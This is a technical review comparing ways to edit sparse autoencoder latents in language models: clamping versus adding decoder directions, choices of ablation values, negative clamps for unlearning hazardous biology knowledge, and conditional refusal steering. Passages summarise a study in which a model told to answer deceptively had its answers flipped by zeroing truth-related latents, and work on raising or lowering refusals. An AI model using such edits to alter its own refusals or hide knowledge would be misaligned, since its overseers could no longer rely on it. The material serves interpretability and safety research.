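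The overall scores also show how often steering failed. The harmonic mean of the three grades is zero if any grade is zero, and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56% of the answers got a zero on some criterion. By the same arithmetic, at least four in five answers failed this way under SAE steering in AxBench. When scores are that low, a ranking of addition and clamping depends on a small minority of answers, and it may be a poor guide to how the operations compare when the latent steers well.

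These failures don't show in the average grades. With addition, the Eiffel Tower answers averaged 1.03 for concept inclusion, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those averages is about 1.0, more than twice the actual score, because different answers failed in different ways.

Louapre calculates that with 400 answers per method, a difference of about 14% of a standard deviation is statistically significant, but does not say whether the gain from clamping passes that threshold. Even if it does, the 400 prompts test only one latent, so they provide very little evidence about latents in general.

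### Adding more Eiffel Tower latents

Clamping alone still worked much less well than simply instructing the model to mention the tower. Louapre next lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 and added a repetition penalty, which makes tokens the model has already produced less likely. These changes clearly improved fluency without reducing concept inclusion. The final Eiffel Tower results therefore reflect changes to both the edit and how text was generated. AxBench did not use a repetition penalty, on the grounds that it does not resemble normal use.

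Louapre then tried to steer several latents at once. Louapre had found 19 latents for the tower across the seven layers with available SAEs, and kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Testing every combination of strengths for the eight latents would have taken far too long, so the search used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try.

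Steering two latents (one in layer 15 and one in layer 19) or all eight worked only marginally better than steering one. Fluency and instruction following rose slightly, and concept inclusion fell slightly. Louapre suggests that the latents may be redundant, since those in layers 15 and 19 respond to several of the same texts, or that the search missed the best settings because the scores were so noisy.

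Clamping may have contributed to this result, if the runs kept the clamping that Louapre had just adopted. An edit at layer 11 can activate the tower latent at layer 15 in the same forward pass. The clamp at layer 15 then adds only the difference between its target value and that activation, whereas addition would add the full amount on top of it.

### Why might the two experiments disagree?

Louapre suggests that the model or the concept might explain the conflict with AxBench. The model alone seems unlikely to explain it, because Jørgensen and Hansen improved on earlier SAE results while clamping latents in a Gemma 2 9B model. The choice of latents may matter more. Bao and colleagues list a score of 0.546 on Gemma 2 9B for latents that Arad and colleagues carefully selected, compared with AxBench's original average of about 0.2. If the choice of latent matters that much, it could easily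 hide or reverse a small difference between clamping a latent and adding its decoder direction.

The difference in concepts is a more plausible explanation, and it would mean that the results don't really contradict each other. AxBench averages over hundreds of concepts, so addition can do better on average even if clamping does better for many individual latents. The tower latent was also hand-picked and unambiguous.

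Differences in the reference maximum could also matter, because AxBench sets strength in multiples of each latent's maximum activation. An inaccurate maximum rescales the clamping target and the addition coefficient equally, so it does not directly favour either operation, but it changes how the target compares with the latent's natural activations. If the target is too low, ordinary clamping suppresses the latent where the text mentions the concept. The one-sided clamp avoids this, so comparing the two clamps at the same target would show how much the suppression matters. Suppression cannot explain the Eiffel Tower result, because the target of 8.5 was well above the recorded maximum.

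Louapre also offers two reasons why clamping might help, one of which is that it prevents excessive activation. On a token where the tower latent naturally reaches 4.77, addition raises it to 13.3, while clamping holds it at 8.5. This is a real risk, because the tuning runs broke down at coefficients above 10. However, those runs lost fluency as well as the concept. If clamping prevented many such failures, fluency should have improved too, but Louapre reports a gain only in concept inclusion.

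The other possible reason is that later parts of the model may contain suppressor latents, which weaken a concept that is artificially strong. Clamping might counteract them by holding the clamped latent at a fixed level. Louapre proposes looking for suppressor latents by studying answers such as "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not."

The simple version of this explanation is unlikely because of the order of the layers. The edit is applied at the output of layer 15, so it can trigger suppression only in layers 16 and above. The clamp reads its latent at layer 15, so for a fixed text it reads the same value whether or not anyone is steering. Suppression can change that value only by changing which words the model writes. Even then, a clamp that sets the latent never pushes by more than 8.5, so it cannot compensate for suppression by pushing harder than addition does.

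The argument could still hold indirectly, since clamping makes a smaller edit at tokens about the tower and so may provoke less suppression later. A clamp that sets the projection d·h, rather than the latent's activation, does push harder when d·h is negative.

It is unclear which clamp Louapre used. The article describes keeping the feature "always activated at a certain level" but gives no formula. The code printed with the article performs only addition, and it stores a layer, a strength and a vector for each edit, with no encoder. This is consistent with a projection clamp but does not rule out a clamp on the latent. The difference affects the comparison with AxBench because projection clamping can make larger edits than addition, even at tokens where the latent is inactive. If Louapre used projection clamping, some of the gain could come from a larger average edit.

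A better test would run addition and both kinds of clamp on the same latents, each over a full range of strengths, and record z and d·h at every generated token. The Eiffel Tower comparison used only one strength, which had been tuned for addition. That may have put clamping at a disadvantage, but we cannot tell from one strength whether addition would have achieved the same gain with a slightly different coefficient.

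### Steering vectors trained for the purpose

Bao and colleagues compare addition and clamping in theory, but for trained steering vectors, not SAE latents. A trained steering vector starts as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts it until the model writes about a chosen concept. The method learns a direction v and a multiplier α together. Addition gives h + αv, and clamping gives

h′ = h + αv − (u·h)u,

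where u is v scaled to length one. This is projection clamping, with a target of α times the length of v.

According to the analysis, the learning rates for α and v should vary inversely for both operations, so that as the number of dimensions n grows, the edit neither vanishes nor explodes and both α and v keep learning. For example, if the rate for v shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the rate for α should grow in proportion to √n. The starting sizes of v and α should not grow faster than their learning rates.

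Clamping has one advantage in theory. With badly chosen settings, αv can shrink until adding it does almost nothing. Clamping still subtracts (u·h)u, which does not vanish after the first training steps, so the edit keeps a reasonable size. In experiments, however, Bao and colleagues found "no essential difference" between the two operations, and they recommend addition because it is simpler and takes less compute.

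Computation is a weak reason to choose one method over the other. Clamping takes at least 4n arithmetic operations per token and addition takes at least n, but in a worked example for Llama 2 7B, either one adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the computation needed to process the prompt.

The equal performance of clamping and addition with trained vectors also doesn't carry over directly to SAEs. Training can adapt the direction and the multiplier to whichever operation is in use, so a vector trained with clamping may differ from one trained with addition and still steer just as well. But an SAE's decoder direction is fixed before the researcher chooses an operation, so switching from addition to clamping leaves only the strength to adjust.

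## What value should replace a latent that is being removed?

Removing a latent means clamping it to a value that represents its absence. Zero is the obvious choice, but researchers also use the latent's average activation, its activation on another input, or a negative number. When the error term is kept, these values change the model's activations differently, and researchers can use them to answer different questions.

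| Replacement | Edit at a token | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −zd | how the output changes if the latent is never active |
| A reference average r | (r − z)d | how it changes if the latent stays at its usual level whatever the input |
| Resampling: the activation z′ from a random other input | (z′ − z)d | how it changes if the latent takes natural values unrelated to this input |
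| A negative value −c | (−c − z)d | how it changes if the activation moves against the latent's direction |

Zero is the only replacement that requires no further choices, since the others need a reference set, a supply of other inputs or a value for c. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which compares SAEs trained on the same image encoder, uses zero because it "has no strength to tune".

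### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a value can harm the output. Deletion removes the information about the input that the original value carried to later layers. Spoofing adds false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one, or can clash with the rest of the activation and produce a state that never occurred in training. To find out how much a model relies on a latent, a researcher needs to measure the effect of deletion alone.

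Resampling can spoof badly, meaning that the replacement value gives later layers misleading information. If a latent for Turkish place names takes its value from a text about Ankara while the model is processing a recipe, later layers receive evidence of a Turkish city. Setting the latent to zero can also spoof if the latent is normally active on every input, because later layers have never operated without it.

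Li and Janson's remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces a component's value with the constant that keeps the output closest to the original on average over a task. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. This includes random replacements, because their expected loss is an average of the losses from constant values, and the best constant does at least as well as that average. Like zero, mean and resampled values, the optimal constant contains no information about the individual input, so any extra damage from those other ablations must come from spoofing.

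### A rare latent and a dense one

If a latent is active on 1% of tokens, always at strength 5, its average activation is 0.05. On those tokens, zero ablation subtracts 5d, where d is the latent's decoder direction, and mean ablation subtracts 4.95d, nearly the same edit. But mean ablation also adds 0.05d at the other 99% of tokens.

These traces are tiny, but they all point in the same direction, so over 1,000 tokens they add up to 49.5d, exactly the amount that mean ablation removes from the ten active tokens. An attention head that averages over the whole text would pick up as much of the concept after mean ablation as before, and nothing after zero ablation. Mean ablation can therefore miss a latent that matters because of how often it is active in a text.

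By contrast, resampling this latent removes the concept from about ten of the same 1,000 tokens and adds it at full strength to about ten others.

Now take a dense latent, active almost everywhere, with an average of 4. At a token where z = 5, zero ablation removes 5 and mean ablation removes 1. For any constant replacement r and a unit-length d, the squared length of the edit, averaged over tokens, is

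variance of z + (r − mean of z)².

The mean makes this as small as possible, and zero adds the square of the mean. Resampling gives twice the variance. If the dense latent has a standard deviation of 1, the average squared lengths are:

| Replacement | Rare latent (5 on 1% of tokens) | Dense latent (mean 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.25 | 17 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 1 |
| Resampled | 0.50 | 2 |

For the rare latent, replacing with zero and replacing with the mean give edits of almost the same size. For the dense latent, zeroing makes the edit's average squared length 17 times larger than using the mean does. Zero is also four standard deviations below the dense latent's average, so later layers may never have received that value in training. If a dense latent also carries a massive activation at the first token, zeroing it can cause another kind of damage.

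### Average over what?

A latent's average activation depends on which texts it is averaged over. Suppose the latent for Turkish place names averages 0.05 over general web text and 1.5 over prompts about Turkey. At a token where z = 3, replacing z with the web average lowers it by 2.95, while replacing it with the Turkey average lowers it by only 1.5. Using the Turkey average also adds 1.5d at every token where the latent was inactive, which is a moderate steering edit towards the concept.

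An average over the task's own prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common. If a latent has an activation of 4 on every prompt, replacing it with its task average changes nothing, even if the model could not do the task without it. Li and Janson's optimal constant has the same limitation, since it is fitted to the same prompts. Both methods measure how much the model relies on the latent to distinguish between the task's prompts. To test whether the model relies on the latent for the task at all, a researcher has to replace it with zero or an average from other text.

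Averaging separately at each position makes this stronger. Imagine a set of ten-token prompts built from one template, with a Turkish place name always at token 4. The latent averages 2.8 there and 0 elsewhere, so its average over all tokens is 0.28. For the prompt where it reaches 3, the edits are:

| Reference | Edit at token 4 | Edit at each other token |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3d | none |
| One average over all positions | −2.72d | 0.28d |
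| A separate average for each position | −0.2d | none |

The position-specific average leaves 93% of the latent in place. This suits an experiment about which place the prompt names, but it would badly understate the effect of naming a Turkish place at all. In ordinary text, token 4 has no fixed role, so a separate average for each position makes little sense.

The term "mean ablation" therefore doesn't fully specify an edit. Guo and colleagues give the reference value its own position index in their formula. In their experiments, they set it to the latent's average over the task, computed on separate prompts.

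### Comparisons on neurons and attention heads

Most of the evidence on zero and mean ablation comes from components other than SAE latents, and it conflicts.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed increasing numbers of feature maps (each holding one unit's outputs across the whole image) from image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled images. Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their training-set averages, even though each location in a map had its own average. Morcos and colleagues therefore used zero in all their other experiments.

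In language models, zero ablation has done more damage than mean ablation. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*) tried to shrink GPT-2 small to the parts it needs for one task, such as completing a three-letter acronym. Working back from the last layer, they ablated one attention head or MLP at a time and removed it permanently if the output distribution changed by less than a threshold. With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, leaving just two attention heads and all the MLPs, and a model 66% smaller still scored 83.6%. They attribute the difference to zeroed components being more likely to push later components outside their normal range.

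Li and Janson measured the same effect one component at a time, also in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". As a check, they used counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names, so most of the context stays the same. The table shows how much of each method's damage remains for the median head or MLP when the optimal constant is used instead. It also shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with the counterfactual ranking.

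| Replacement | Optimal constant's damage, as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson's argument implies that about 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component is spoofing. The rank correlation is also low, which is more worrying for interpretability because it means that zeroing changes which components look important.

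Whether zero is a normal value may explain the conflict with the image networks. Morcos and colleagues' networks used ReLU units, which output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers had often received zeros. An average can be a less natural value for such a unit, especially when many units are held at their averages at once. An attention head has no comparable off state, and zeroing it also removes the constant part of its output, which later layers can depend on.

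A rare SAE latent resembles the ReLU unit in that it is zero on most tokens. Zeroing it also leaves the SAE's bias b unchanged, and b already holds part of the average activation. The results for attention heads are therefore a poor reason to avoid zeroing rare latents, but a reasonable warning about zeroing dense ones.

### Zero against mean on SAE latents

Direct comparisons on SAE latents are few. The nearest is in Guo and colleagues' work, and it compares estimated effects.

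Their estimate uses the gradient of the output, here the log-probability of the correct answer. Let g be the slope of the output along the latent's decoder direction at one token, meaning how fast the output changes as the activation there moves along d. Multiplying this slope by the edit and summing over tokens gives the estimated effect:

- zero ablation: the sum of −z × g
- mean ablation: the sum of (r − z) × g

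The estimates for zero ablation and mean ablation differ by the sum of r × g, which is the estimated effect of adding rd at every token. The exact edits differ by the same addition, since mean ablation is zero ablation plus steering along the decoder direction with strength r. Any disagreement between the two ablations is therefore an effect of that steering.

Guo and colleagues also split the average effect of zero ablation over many prompts into the average activation times the average slope, plus the covariance of activation and slope. The covariance is large when the model is most sensitive to the latent on the prompts where it is most active. Mean ablation has the same covariance term. If r is the latent's exact average at each position, the product term disappears and mean ablation measures only the covariance.

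They give a toy case in which a latent has activation 0 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the output is z²/4. The slope is z/2, so it is 0 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. Applying both ablations, with r = 1, gives:

| | Estimated effects on the two prompts | Estimated average | Actual effects | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0, −2 | −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5 |
| Mean ablation | 0, −1 | −0.5 | +0.25, −0.75 | −0.25 |

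Half of the zero-ablation estimate comes from the covariance, and the mean-ablation estimate keeps only that half. Mean ablation also raises the output on the first prompt, where the latent was never active, but an average over prompts doesn't show this increase.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, covariance was the larger part of the zero-ablation estimate for 17–52% of latent–task combinations, depending on the model. On the Gemma models, the estimated effects of zero and mean ablation were close to zero about equally often (146 of 457 combinations for zero ablation and 142 of 456 for mean ablation on Gemma 2 9B, and 55 of 230 and 57 of 229 on Gemma 2 2B). These similar totals could still hide large differences for individual latents. For the single-latent ablations they actually carried out, Guo and colleagues report only zero ablation, so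 the comparison doesn't show which replacement does more damage in practice.

### Predicting the effect of a zero ablation

The gradient estimate needs only one backward pass per prompt, so screening many latents takes little compute. Guo and colleagues tested it by zeroing latents one at a time and checking whether the output moved in the predicted direction. Across the four models, it did in 91–97% of the cases where zeroing changed the output.

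They compared it with a linear probe, which predicts the answer's log-probability from how far the last token's activation lies along d. The probe got the sign right in only 17–35% of cases. This is worse than guessing, partly because the probe predicts no change from zeroing a latent that is inactive at the last token, and Guo and colleagues count that as a wrong sign. The low score still reflects a real weakness, since the probe misses every edit at an earlier token. On the Gemma models, about 29% of the latent-task combinations had a noticeable estimated effect even though the latent was never active at the last token.

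The estimate is less reliable for the size of an effect. Its correlation with the actual change was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only about 0.6 for the two Gemma models.

In the "Turkish" example, the estimate was close for both latents. On its standardised scale, the predicted change was 0.012 for the top-ranked latent, and the actual change was 0.015. For the 23rd-ranked latent, the predicted change was 0.224 and the actual change was 0.201. Zeroing that latent made "Turkish" more likely and also raised the probability of the right answer to a prompt about Lebanon, from 0.448 to 0.462, and slightly raised it for a prompt about Italy. Removing a latent associated with a task need not make the model worse, because the latent can lower the probability of the correct answer.

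### When zeroing changes behaviour

Zeroing works well in some experiments on groups of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) looked for latents involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt, and zeroed them at the last token while keeping the error term. On one task, zeroing nine such latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing nine others with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Zeroing the identified latents lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design.

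Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then zeroed 16 latents chosen because their decoder directions lined up with a probe for truth and the model's answer was sensitive to them. This flipped about 12% of the answers, compared with about 1% for 16 random latents, and every output was still a valid "True" or "False". As in the "Turkish" example, a larger edit did not have a larger effect. Zeroing 16 latents chosen for alignment with the probe alone flipped only 6% of answers, although they made up 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the more effective set.

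Zeroing more latents doesn't always flip more answers. As Tiwari and colleagues added latents to their set, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 latents, then fell to 10% at 126, because the last ones they added pushed the answer the other way.

A failed ablation is harder to interpret. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied an unwanted behaviour that a model had learned from training examples that warned against it. Clamping four suspected latents to zero left the behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the same latents clamped to zero reduced it to 0%. The paper concludes that other pathways compensate when the latents are missing. But multiplying the latents by 2 or 5 had no significant effect either, so they may have had little to do with the behaviour. The fine-tuning result doesn't rule this out, because fine-tuning also changed the model's weights.

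### Clamping a biology latent below zero

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) make the best-known case for negative values. They wanted two small Gemma models to stop answering questions from WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For gemma-2b-it, that left 172 questions.

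The main example is latent 9163 in layer 9 of that model, which is active on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.88 on the biology questions and 2.6 on ordinary web text. Question 841 asks why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct answer, A, is that human activity exerts selective pressure, and the latent is active mainly on the words in that option.

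Farrell and colleagues clamped the latent to values from 0 down to −200, but only at tokens where it was already active.

| Clamp value | Model's answer to question 841 |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, with probability above 0.99, as before |
| 0 to −5 | very little change |
| −10 to −15 | A begins to lose probability to C |
| −18 to −20 | C, with probability above 0.99 |
| Further down to −200 | little further change |

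The clamp added very little to the loss on web text up to the flip. Beyond the flip, the added loss grew by several orders of magnitude, though from a tiny starting point. Accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions did not drop for clamp values down to −30.

Farrell and colleagues conclude that zero ablation is ineffective for this purpose and that negative values are necessary. The size of the edit explains at least part of this. The latent's maximum on these questions is 10.88, so zeroing it moves the activation by at most that much, while clamping it to −20 moves the activation by more than 20 at every token where the latent is active. The flip requires a negative value nearly twice as large in magnitude as that maximum.

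A high starting probability can also hide an ablation's effect. A probability above 0.99 means that the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, are above 4.6. If they start at 10, halving them lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993. But Farrell and colleagues also saw no drop in the answer's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, until the clamp reached about −10, so the effect of zeroing was probably small and not just hidden by the high probability. Tiwari and colleagues' true-or-false answers were easier to flip because their log-odds averaged only about 2.3 in favour of "True" before the edit.

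The response to the clamp is also highly nonlinear. The output barely changes as the clamp value falls to −5, then changes completely between −10 and −20, so the slope at the unedited activation would do little to predict the change. Guo and colleagues found the same limit in steering tests. When they moved the activation by the latent's maximum activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of the latents they had selected by statistical importance. When they moved it five times as far, this share rose to 65–74%.

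One latent and one question are weak evidence for a general rule, but Farrell and colleagues also tested others. The clamp changed the answer to question 841 in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options. For other latents and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24. Intervening on random latents that were active on the same prompt either left the answer unchanged or changed it with large side effects. Setting a latent to a fixed negative value worked about as well as multiplying its activation by a negative number and had fewer side effects, particularly with several latents at once.

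When applied to 10 to 20 latents, the method eliminated a large share of gemma-2-2b-it's correct answers. It hurt performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU, an existing method that fine-tunes the model's weights, but seemed to increase loss on web text less.

### Removing a concept or adding its opposite

Clamping a latent from z to −c combines two edits. The first, −zd, is zero ablation. The second, −cd, adds a contribution that a standard SAE never produces. Calling the whole edit "removal" assumes that the second edit also removes something that was there.

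A moderate negative value can sometimes remove the part of a concept that zeroing leaves behind, but a more negative one overshoots. In the earlier example where the error term holds part of a concept, zeroing the latent for Turkish place names leaves 1.6 of the original signal of 4. Clamping the latent to −2 makes it contribute −1.6, which cancels the remainder exactly. Clamping it to −5 brings the signal to −2.4, which is as far below zero as the latent's original contribution was above it. The right value depends on how much of the concept lies outside the latent, which varies from token to token.

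The effect of an overshoot on the model depends on whether the concept has an opposite. Zhu and colleagues argue that many do, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. A standard SAE forbids negative activations, so it has to split such a pair into two latents or lose one side. Their AbsTopK SAE allows negative activations, and one of its latents has a positive activation for "man" and a negative one for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. In that SAE, a negative value represents the opposite concept, while zero represents neither.

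The same thing can happen unnoticed in a standard SAE. If the latents for male and female had exactly opposite decoder directions, clamping "male" from 3 to −4 would give the same activation as setting "male" to 0 and "female" to 4. Before using a negative clamp, a researcher can search the dictionary for a latent whose direction is nearly opposite to d. Finding one suggests that the clamp will insert that latent's concept. An empty search is weaker evidence that the clamp won't insert an opposite concept, since the SAE may not have learned a latent for it.

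It is hard to name the opposite of natural selection, and Farrell and colleagues' results don't show whether their clamp removed the model's knowledge or replaced one belief with another. They point out that a model that had lost the knowledge should guess, and be right in about 6 of the 24 orders of the answer choices. A model that had swapped beliefs could be consistently wrong. On question 841 the model was still right in 5 orders, which looks like guessing. But in the order they examined closely, it chose C with near certainty, which a guessing model would not be expected to do.

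Another, simpler explanation is that the clamp mostly edits the words of option A, because the latent is mainly active there. These edits may make the model less likely to choose that option, or prevent later layers from processing its text correctly, without changing the model's knowledge about bats. A question without listed options would avoid this problem.

Removing a latent can also make a model switch confidently to another answer without injecting the latent's opposite. In one test by Tiwari and colleagues, which used no negative values, 90 of 800 answers flipped, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The latents supplied evidence for "True", and with only two possible answers, removing that evidence favours "False".

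Farrell and colleagues' most informative test separates the effect of when the edit happens from the effect of the vector it adds. They kept the original latents as triggers, but whenever one was active, they clamped a randomly chosen latent to a large negative value. This leaves the biology latents in place, so any loss of biology answers must come from the added vector. In gemma-2-2b-it, the random directions removed far fewer correct answers and increased loss on web text more, so the specific decoder directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the model used in the bat question example, some random directions worked as well as the original ones.

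For gemma-2b-it, then, the encoder may have mainly detected biology text, triggering a large vector that disrupted the model. That can be enough to block answers, but it isn't evidence that the latent's direction represents the knowledge. The experiment covers only one SAE per model, so it is unclear why the two differ.

A more direct test of removal is to add −cd on text without the concept. If the negative part only removes the concept, it should have almost no effect there. A conditional clamp like Farrell and colleagues' cannot be tested this way because it does not change those tokens. Later unlearning work, such as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), has kept and refined the condition.

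## Should the edit apply only where the latent is already active?

Farrell and colleagues clamped their biology latents only at tokens where the latents were already active, which avoided adding a large negative vector in most ordinary text. A constant edit acts at every token, whether or not the latent's concept is present.

Some operations change the latent only where it is already active, without an extra rule in the code, because their formulas leave z = 0 unchanged. In the table, every operation except zero ablation raises the latent from 3 to 15 where it is clearly active.

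| Operation | Edit where z = 0 | Edit where z = 0.1 | Edit where z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | none | −0.1d | −3d |
| Multiplying by 5 | none | 0.4d | 12d |
| Conditional clamp to 15 | none | 14.9d | 12d |
| Ordinary clamp to 15 | 15d | 14.9d | 12d |
| Adding 12d | 12d | 12d | 12d |

Mean ablation also acts everywhere.

The two ways of strengthening a latent conditionally differ in the middle column. Multiplying a weak activation makes only a small edit, but a conditional clamp makes nearly its full edit whenever the latent is active at all, so a weak false firing does as much harm as a strong one.

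Constant edits can damage text even when they promote the right concept. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) lists repetitive output such as "Since Since Since..." among the side effects of adding the same vector at every generation step. To fix this, the paper reduces the edit's strength as the text grows, so the strength depends on position rather than on the latent's activation.

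### Multiplying a latent

Multiplication can strengthen a concept that is already present, but it can't introduce one. If the Golden Gate Bridge latent is inactive throughout a bread recipe, multiplying its activation by 1,000 changes nothing. Making a model bring up a new topic therefore requires addition or an ordinary clamp. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* compares a multiplicative method with an additive one that shifts each chosen latent by an amount scaled to its typical activation, which can switch on latents that were off.

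A multiplicative edit can still change every input. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers an image encoder by multiplying all of an image's active latents by a factor γ, decoding, and subtracting the unamplified reconstruction. Apart from a final scaling, this is the multiplicative edit of Jin and colleagues applied to every active latent. Every image has some active latents, so the method edits every image. If the SAE reconstructs well, the active latents' contributions add up to about h − b, where h is the activation and b is the SAE's bias, so the edit pushes h further from b whatever the image shows.

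### A detector and a change

The result of a conditional edit depends on both the latent's encoder, which determines where the edit applies, and its decoder direction, which determines what the edit adds. Suppose a conditional clamp makes a model fail 30% of the biology questions it previously answered correctly. The encoder may have detected only 30% of those questions, with the edit working on every one, or it may have detected all of them, with the edit working on only 30%.

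The two parts can differ a lot in quality. For example, Tan and colleagues' AI agents chose latents that detected their concepts well but steered poorly.

To separate the effect of the trigger from that of the direction, a researcher has to change one and hold the other fixed. Farrell and colleagues kept the biology latents as triggers but clamped random latents. The reverse test keeps the direction and changes the trigger, which doesn't have to be the steered latent's current activation. *SteerAct* (2026), a method for models that produce actions, compares the latent's activation history with those of a few successful and failed runs to determine whether to intervene and how strongly.

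### Refusal in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of one direction under different triggers. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse harmful requests more often. They asked it for a manual on making Molotov cocktails, which it refused to write, and collected the 52 latents active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped each latent to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts. Clamping latent 22373 increased refusals the most.

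In the main experiments they clamped this latent at all times and restored the error term. In an appendix they applied the same clamp only when a separate fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model classified the prompt as unsafe. The refusal figures below are for WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes disguised requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

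| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Always clamp to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Always clamp to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Clamp to 12 if the classifier fires | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |
| System prompt about safety | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |

The constant clamp to 12 halved the MMLU score because the steered model gave more wrong answers, not because it refused questions. O'Brien and colleagues found no case where it refused a benchmark question, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. The damage is not specific to the refusal latent. Clamping a philosophy latent could hurt the benchmark scores even more, and it led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a constant clamp on a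 refusal latent also raised refusals of unsafe prompts, from 59.8% to 80.0%, and cut the GSM8K score from 78.9% to 60.7%.

Conditional clamping, which edits only the prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe, kept 73% of the gain in refusals of unsafe prompts and only 5% of the rise in refusals of safe ones. Constant clamping used the same direction and strength, so most of its damage came from editing prompts that didn't need it. The other 27% of the gain was lost on unsafe prompts that the classifier missed.

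The conditional method is supposed to bypass the SAE for prompts judged safe, so its benchmark scores should match the original model's unless the classifier fired. Yet the GSM8K score rose by two points. The scores on GSM8K, MMLU and a benchmark of common misconceptions are all within a point of those Phi-3 Mini gets when it runs on unedited SAE reconstructions. The code may have used reconstructions even for prompts judged safe, or the similarity may be chance. Either way, the small drop in MMLU is not good evidence that the classifier fired on harmless prompts.

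O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying latent 22373, hoping to limit the edit to prompts where it was already active, but this worked badly. A factor of 500 raised refusals of safe prompts from 21.6% to 74.0% on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose by only one point, from 90.5%. The MMLU score fell to 1.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers.

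The size of the factor suggests why. If multiplying by 500 brings the latent to about 10, where clamping starts to change the output, its original value was about 0.02. O'Brien and colleagues describe the multiplied number as the "pre-activation", and their SAE keeps only the 32 highest-scoring latents at each token. If they multiplied before that selection, a score normally too low to be kept could become one of the 32. The edit would then act at many tokens where the latent would otherwise be inactive. Anyone reproducing a multiplicative edit needs to know whether the multiplication comes before or after the SAE selects its active latents.

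Whether refusing a safe prompt counts as damage depends on the experiment's aim. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steers a Qwen3 model to refuse every request, harmless or not, and counts each refusal as a success. A constant edit suits that test, but a high score does not show whether the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

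### Unlearning with stricter triggers

Even with its condition, Farrell and colleagues' clamp hurt unrelated answers more than RMU fine-tuning did. Two later papers tried to improve the trigger.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* also decides token by token whether to edit, but sets the threshold slightly above zero. It tests two methods on Gemma 2 2B, using latents that are often active on hazardous biology texts and rarely on safe ones. Clamp Prime sets each triggered latent to a negative value, −300 in the best run. Refusal Clamp uses the biology latents only as triggers. If any exceeds 0.05, it sets a different latent, labelled as relating to refusal, to −500.

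| Method | Hazardous biology questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

With four options per question, guessing gives 25%. On the hazardous questions, both clamps came closer to 25% than RMU did, but both also lost some general knowledge, which RMU did not. The paper combines the two accuracies into one score, on which Refusal Clamp gets 0.823, RMU 0.807 and Clamp Prime 0.796. These differences are small, and the ranking depends on how the formula weights each kind of loss. The comparison also slightly favours the clamps, because their latents were chosen to spare safe biology, while RMU was trained to preserve general encyclopedia text. The table of best scores omits the method of Farrell and colleagues, so it doesn't show how much the higher threshold helped.

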